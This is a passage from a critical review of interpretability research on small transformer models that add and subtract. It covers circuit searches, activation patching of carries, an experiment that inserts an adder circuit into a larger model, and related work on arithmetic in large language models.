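This was good evidence that the models compute base adds and single-pair carries. Although the abstract used the words "fully verify", nobody had yet shown causally that a network computes the resolved carry across several digits, the step that distinguishes an accurate adder from the one-layer model.

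### One skeleton in 27 models

The July 2026 version describes this as a gap and tries to close it. Quirke and colleagues now had 46 models, which differed in random seed, number of layers, length of the numbers and operation. Of these, 29 met the threshold of fewer than ten errors in a million. All but two of those can add, either as their only task or alongside subtraction.

An automated program searched each model for a node that performed each subtask at each digit. A candidate had to attend to the right digits, be at a token position where the calculation was possible, and have the expected structure in its output, such as three clusters for a three-state carry. It also had to come after the nodes whose results it needed. The six-digit adder had more than 30 such constraints. The program then ablated each candidate to check that the predicted kind of error appeared.

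The search found every required subtask, in a permissible order, in all 27 accurate addition and mixed models (mixed models both add and subtract). Which heads performed each subtask varied between models, as did the number of heads that duplicated each other's work. Because the search was automatic and the maps for each model are public, other researchers can check the result without repeating the manual analysis.

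The result is much broader than anything from 2024, but the test was less demanding than a reader might infer from the number 27. The search looked for a known list of subtasks. Any model that adds correctly must use information about base sums and carries somewhere, and no model can process a digit pair before it has read both digits, so some of the constraints would hold under many different algorithms. It would be useful to compare how often the same search finds a complete skeleton in the 17 models that missed the accuracy threshold.

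### Is the mapped circuit enough?

Quirke and colleagues also tested whether the nodes on the map can do the addition without the others. A two-layer model with three heads has eight nodes at each token position, and a five-digit sum takes up 19 positions in the newer format, where answers begin with a sign, so there are 152 nodes in total. They kept the 48 on the map and replaced the output of each of the others with its average. The model retained 94% of its normal accuracy.

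They then replaced the other nodes' outputs with outputs from randomly chosen questions. This is a harsher test than using averages, which are fairly neutral, because an output from another question contains specific information that is probably wrong for this one. The model retained 0.62 of its accuracy. When they kept 48 random nodes instead, it retained 0.00 under both methods.

Outperforming random nodes is easy because an adder needs a base add for every digit, and a random third of the nodes will almost always leave out something essential. The drop from 0.94 to 0.62 is more informative because it shows that nodes outside the map can still disturb the answer quite often, so the map doesn't isolate everything that matters.

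The 0.94 figure is also weak evidence about how the reduced model handles cascades. If the test sums were random, a circuit that can't handle long cascades could still get about 98.7% right, as the one-layer model does. The 6% that the reduced model loses could include every long cascade in the test.

Other extracted circuits have similar trouble with the last few cases. Somani tried to find small circuits in a trained language model before deciding to rebuild one. The best candidate for closing quotation marks was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For brackets, a very similar task, the only circuit that got all 512 right included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

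### Patching the resolved carry

The most important new evidence comes from four models: a six-digit adder, an eight-digit adder, and a mixed model for each length. Quirke and colleagues took pairs of questions that differ in the carry that decides one answer digit, and swapped the relevant activations between them. Only that digit changed. When the two questions had the same carry, the swap did not change the digit.

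In a small example, 555 + 448 and 555 + 444 have the same hundreds and tens digits, and those pairs are uncertain because each adds to 9. The first answer starts with 1 and the second with 0 only because of the units. Suppose a researcher takes the carry used for the leading digit in the second sum and inserts it into the first. If the model uses a resolved carry, it should now write 0 as the first digit. In a long sum, a model that used only the nearest two or three columns would have no such carry to swap.

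They combined this with edge path-patching, which changes what one node passes to another while leaving the first node's other connections alone. This let them trace the carry from the nodes near the end of the question to the position where the model writes the digit. Several heads deliver the carry, and no single node is necessary. This redundancy limits what ablating nodes one at a time can show, because a duplicate may compensate for the missing node.

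The researchers also tested how the model uses the carry once it arrives, by moving the input gradually from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value. The answer switched at a threshold rather than changing gradually, as expected if the model treats the carry as yes or no. They found the same behaviour in adders for 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits, and in the mixed models.

Together, these results are much stronger evidence than the clusters and ablations of 2024. They make it hard to argue that the accurate models contain information about long cascades but don't use it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) gives some independent support from another task, multiplication. It patched a small transformer at the position where the model predicts a particular digit. In the later layers, up to 84% of the time, the model answered as if the carry had changed, while patching any other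 position had almost no effect.

But the tests fit the published algorithm less neatly than they fit the general claim that the models resolve carries:

- In the algorithm, each pair has a three-state carry. In the patching experiments, each pair's own carry acts as a yes-or-no value.
- In the algorithm, the model has resolved every carry by the equals sign. In the experiments, the resolved carry appears only when the model needs it for an answer digit, with a lag of two tokens in the five- and six-digit models and three in the eight-digit ones.

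The yes-or-no carry is consistent with this account, since a pair is uncertain exactly when its base add is 9, and the model could combine the two. The multiplication study also found that carries with a longer history take effect only in later layers, so late resolution may be common. Still, a model could resolve carries correctly in several ways, and the evidence that these models do so is stronger than the evidence that they use this particular method. Quirke and colleagues themselves say that a trained model may use a different valid algorithm from the one a person would write down.

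They also acknowledge that the detailed causal work covers only four models, so for most of the 27 the evidence is the automated search and its ablations. The test of whether the mapped nodes are enough used a single seed for each model and type of question. For long sums, they have only weak evidence about where the carry originates, although the final step, adding the carry to the answer digit, looks the same at every length they tested.

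## Copying an adder into a larger model: evidence on reuse and trust

In 2024, Quirke and colleagues wanted their accurate adders to serve as components for other models, mainly to save effort. They argued that fully understanding a large model takes far too much work, but understanding a small model that does one task is manageable. If researchers verify a small model and insert it into a larger one, and the larger one uses it, they only have to verify what is new. Small teams could build verified parts for reuse in many large language models.

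Software engineers do something similar when they test a library thoroughly and then use it in many programs. This works because adding a library to a program leaves the library's code unchanged. Further training changes a network's weights, so the 2024 argument depends on how that training affects the inserted part.

### The experiment

Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained addition model into the first two layers and first three heads of a larger, untrained model, guessing that this placement would encourage reuse. In their main example, the addition model handled six-digit numbers and had two layers and three heads, while the larger model had three layers and four heads. They then trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, with enriched data for both. They made 14 mixed models by insertion and trained another 9 from scratch.

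Subtraction closely resembles addition, with borrows in place of carries. A column has to borrow (1) if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, and doesn't (0) if the upper digit is larger. If the two are equal, the column borrows only when the column to its right borrows from it, so the value is uncertain (U). Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 borrow, 45 don't and 10 are uncertain, the same frequencies as for carries. The rule that resolves uncertain carries also resolves uncertain borrows.

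The match arises because subtraction can be turned into addition. To subtract a number, one can replace each of its digits *d* with 9 − *d*, add the result, and add 1. So 325 − 129 becomes 325 + 870 + 1 = 1196, and dropping the leading 1 gives 196. This replacement turns a pair of equal digits into a pair that sums to 9. A network that can add already has most of what it needs to subtract, so subtraction is about as favourable a test of reuse as one could choose.

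Negative answers make subtraction harder. The models write the sign before any digit, so they must first work out the borrows across the whole number. If the answer is negative, they must then subtract the first number from the second instead, which involves a separate set of borrows.

| | 325 − 129 | 325 − 329 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds pair | 3 > 1: 0 | 3 = 3: U |
| Tens pair | 2 = 2: U | 2 = 2: U |
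| Units pair | 5 < 9: 1 | 5 < 9: 1 |
| Resolved borrow out of the hundreds | 0, so the sign is + | 1, so the sign is − |
| Digit differences to use | First minus second: 2, 0, 6 | Second minus first: 0, 0, 4 |
| Columns that must lend to the right | Hundreds and tens | None |
| Answer | +196 | −004 |

A model that subtracted 329 from 325 in the usual direction would write 996, which is wrong in every digit. (The printed definition has no special case for the units, so it leaves 325 − 325 uncertain all the way down. A working version has to treat equal units digits as not borrowing.)

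Once the model has written the sign, later token positions can read it directly. Quirke and colleagues found heads that attend to the sign and to the operator in the question. Together, the sign and operator determine whether the calculation is addition, subtraction with a positive answer, or subtraction with a negative answer.

### How much of the adder the larger model used

In one sample mixed model, Quirke and colleagues counted the nodes that mattered for each type of question. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

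| Type of question | Nodes used | Inserted | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| Any of the three | 96 | 48 | 48 |

All 48 inserted nodes were still in use. In a map of a six-digit mixed model, 39 of them had gone from serving only addition to serving two or three types of question. Interpretability researchers call nodes that serve more than one operation polysemantic.

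Quirke and colleagues hypothesize that the three calculations can share a node because they have the same form. Each turns a pair of digits into a single digit, so a head that already fetches the right pair for addition is useful for all three. The node has no information about which operation the question calls for, so they suppose that it supplies all three results at once. Other heads would bring in the operator and the sign, and an MLP layer would then pick the result that fits. Their maps are consistent with this hypothesis. The same heads carry the base add and both kinds of difference for a given digit, and other heads at the same positions attend to the operator and the sign.

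The table shows extensive reuse, but it also reveals a problem for the trust argument. Before insertion, the adder did addition by itself. Afterwards, addition also relied on 19 nodes outside the inserted part, and 6 of the 48 inserted nodes no longer mattered for addition. Some of the 19 presumably help to choose between operations. Verifying addition in the larger model therefore means checking more than the part already verified.

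It also isn't clear that insertion causes the sharing. Mixed models trained from scratch have polysemantic nodes too, and the accurate ones contain the same circuit skeleton. A network that learns two similar operations seems to share parts between them whether or not it starts with an inserted adder.

Insertion may still make training easier. For six-digit questions, Quirke and colleagues list two mixed models with the same size, random seed and number of training steps. The one trained from scratch made one error in a million additions and none in a million subtractions, and the one with an inserted adder made none in either, so there was little room for improvement. At ten digits, a model trained from scratch made 295 subtraction errors per million after 75,000 steps, while one with an inserted adder and fewer heads made 7 after 50,000 steps. The difference is large, but it comes from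 a single pair of runs, and the inserted adder had to be trained first.

### Whether the verification survives

Quirke and colleagues tried to keep the inserted part intact by copying its original weights back every 100 training steps. They expected this to make the finished model easier to interpret. They ran two versions, once each, on six-digit questions:

- Restoring only the attention heads gave 3 addition errors and 8 subtraction errors per million.
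- Restoring the heads and the MLP layers gave 17 and 3,120.

For comparison, the six-digit models whose inserted weights were free to change made 0 to 3 addition errors and 0 to 5 subtraction errors. Quirke and colleagues concluded that both kinds of restoration constrained the model too much.

The evidence for that is much stronger for the MLP layers than for the heads. Restoring the heads did little harm, and the model would still have met the accuracy threshold on each operation. This makes sense because the heads move digits around, and subtraction needs the same digits in the same places as addition. The two operations differ in the result that each pair of digits should produce, which the MLP layers handle.

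Both runs are flawed tests. The model with restored MLP layers had three heads per layer instead of four, which left no spare head in its first two layers to learn anything new. This could account for part of the damage. Periodically restoring the inserted weights also differs from freezing them, because the weights drift for up to 100 steps and the rest of the network adapts to the drifted version before the originals are restored. Excluding the inserted weights from training altogether would avoid this.

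But even if the adder's weights stayed exactly the same, its verification would not carry over to the larger model. Each node reads from the working memory at its token position, and the larger model's new nodes also write to that memory. The verified adder never received such inputs, so nobody has checked what it does with them.

The inserted circuit had changed in the mixed models that worked best, so the researchers had to analyse it again. They had trouble with this second analysis, mainly on subtraction. When they kept only the mapped nodes of the six-digit mixed model, as they had with the five-digit adder, the model retained 0.89 of its accuracy on addition, but about 0.5 on subtraction with positive answers and 0.37 with negative ones. At eight digits, it retained 0.19 on subtraction with positive answers and 0.66 with negative ones.

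The map had missed redundant heads because their duplicates hid their importance from the search. Restoring about ten nodes raised the retained accuracy to at least 0.94.

That is a good repair, and it shows why it's worth testing a map by removing everything that isn't on it. It also shows how easy it is to overestimate one's understanding of a model. These were small networks that did two kinds of arithmetic, and the researchers had already reverse-engineered the adder, yet their first map left out nodes that accounted for half or more of the accuracy on subtraction.

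The mixed models also contain calculations that one wouldn't expect from the algorithm. For example, Quirke and colleagues found some at the first token position, when the model has seen only one digit. They think the model uses a rule of thumb that the answer is more likely to be positive if the first number starts with 8 or 9. When it starts with 9, the answer is positive in about 95% of random subtractions. For the other 5%, the model needs some way to override the guess, and a verifier would have to find that too.

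If people can specify a task as precisely as addition, they can usually write an ordinary program for it, and a language model can call a program such as a calculator. Inserted circuits would be most useful for tasks that have no such program, but those are the tasks for which it is hardest to say what a verified circuit should do.

### What the later version claims

In the July 2026 version, Quirke and colleagues dropped most of the 2024 argument about trust, along with the known-good standard. They now use insertion to test whether what a model has learned about addition helps it learn subtraction. They describe their account of the algorithm as "a hypothesis to be attacked, not defended". About large models, they write only that "larger LLMs could in principle adopt the same mechanisms" given suitable training and data, and do not claim that anyone can transfer a circuit into one.

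The evidence supports the narrower claims much better. The experiments show that an adder's weights are a workable starting point for a model that also subtracts, but not that verifying the adder first saved any effort. Showing that would require comparing the work of verifying two mixed models, one with an inserted adder and one without, and Quirke and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

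### Addition in large language models

Large models apparently add differently. In work published in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models from 2024. Quirke and colleagues summarise the mechanism as "bespoke" circuits that combine lookup tables with estimates of magnitude. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5, and only 95 fits both. The last-digit lookup resembles base add, but the rough estimate takes the place of the explicit carry in the small adders.

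More recent work also finds an approximate method. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the "carry potential", and rounds it down to get the carry. A column's carry potential is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the digits in the column after that divided by 100, and so on.

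For the leading digit of 445 + 555, this gives 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, so there is a carry. For 444 + 555, it gives 0.999, so there is no carry. The small adders' three-state carry separates the two cases exactly, however long the cascade is. A noisy estimate would often confuse them, and each further pair of digits that sums to 9 makes the gap between the two values ten times smaller.

Wen and colleagues report that the model's errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number, as their proposal predicts. But a simpler limitation could produce the same pattern as a noisy estimate. The one-layer adder doesn't use columns that are too far to the right, and its failures on long cascades also occur very close to whole numbers. The model's final-layer activations are better evidence for a continuous estimate. In a plot of sums with the same column total, the activations change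 smoothly with the carry potential instead of forming only separate clusters for each carry, though a plot can't establish that the model uses this information.

Wen and colleagues also found another way to make such a model more reliable. Small classifiers can read the column sum and the carry potential from the model's activations, even on many questions that the model gets wrong. Comparing the two readings while the model is answering, and correcting the digit if it doesn't fit, recovers much of the lost accuracy. This doesn't require verifying or replacing the underlying circuit.

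Inserting a small adder into a large model would also be difficult because the two split numbers into tokens differently. The adders' heads fetch single digits from separate positions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama-3.1-8B represents most two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens. In such a model, 445 takes up one position, so there are no separate digits to fetch. The larger model would need extra components to split numbers into digits, recognise when a problem calls for addition, and turn the result back into tokens, and verifying the adder would not show whether those components work.

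Researchers don't yet agree on a general account of how large language models do arithmetic, the process an inserted adder would replace. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in these models as an open problem.

### Isolating and combining circuits in other tasks

Quirke and Neo later studied a task between arithmetic and ordinary language. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn requests such as "Show me the salary from employees" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They built a dataset with five levels of difficulty and fine-tuned models with 33 million, 500 million and one billion parameters. They tried to isolate the circuits that perform this task, a necessary step before moving a circuit into another model, but they did not insert a circuit into any of the models.

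This worked reasonably well in the smallest model, where keeping 14 of the 32 attention heads recovered 85% of the accuracy on the simplest queries. In the two larger models, keeping only the heads that the search had identified recovered just 5% to 10%. Harrasse and colleagues then kept every layer that contained an important head. For the 500-million-parameter model, this meant keeping 14 of 24 layers and recovered only 72% of the accuracy, so the result isn't much of a reusable component.

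Harrasse and colleagues report that the circuits found by their two search methods overlapped more than chance would predict. In the first layer, this was true for only three of the four combinations of model and task they list. For the other combination, the overlap was 70%, compared with 75% for random circuits.

The most encouraging result on combining circuits comes from Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained one model with about 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, such as reversing or repeating a string. For each operation, they searched for a circuit, a small set of neurons that could perform it with all the others fixed at their average values. They then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either one.

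Some merged circuits could do things that neither original could. One operation, "echo", copies a string and then repeats its last symbol. The circuits for repeating and reversing a string both failed at it, but the merged circuit got 78% right. Merging could also lower accuracy. The reversing circuit was up to 96% accurate on its own task, but only 45% accurate when merged with the circuit that swaps the first and last symbols.

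This is some evidence that networks contain parts that people can recombine. It is weaker evidence that a part can be moved between networks, because all the circuits came from one model, which had already learned to echo. Merging two of them may just have activated enough of that ability. Mondorf and colleagues also acknowledge that their search doesn't guarantee a complete circuit. The map of the mixed model missed its redundant heads because of the same weakness.

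Nobody seems to have published an experiment that copies a verified adder into a pretrained language model, though this is the experiment most needed to support the 2024 argument. For it to succeed, researchers would have to show more than better scores on sums. They would have to show that the model actually uses the inserted circuit to add, that the circuit still works as it did when they verified it, and that checking all this takes less effort than analysing the model's own arithmetic from scratch.
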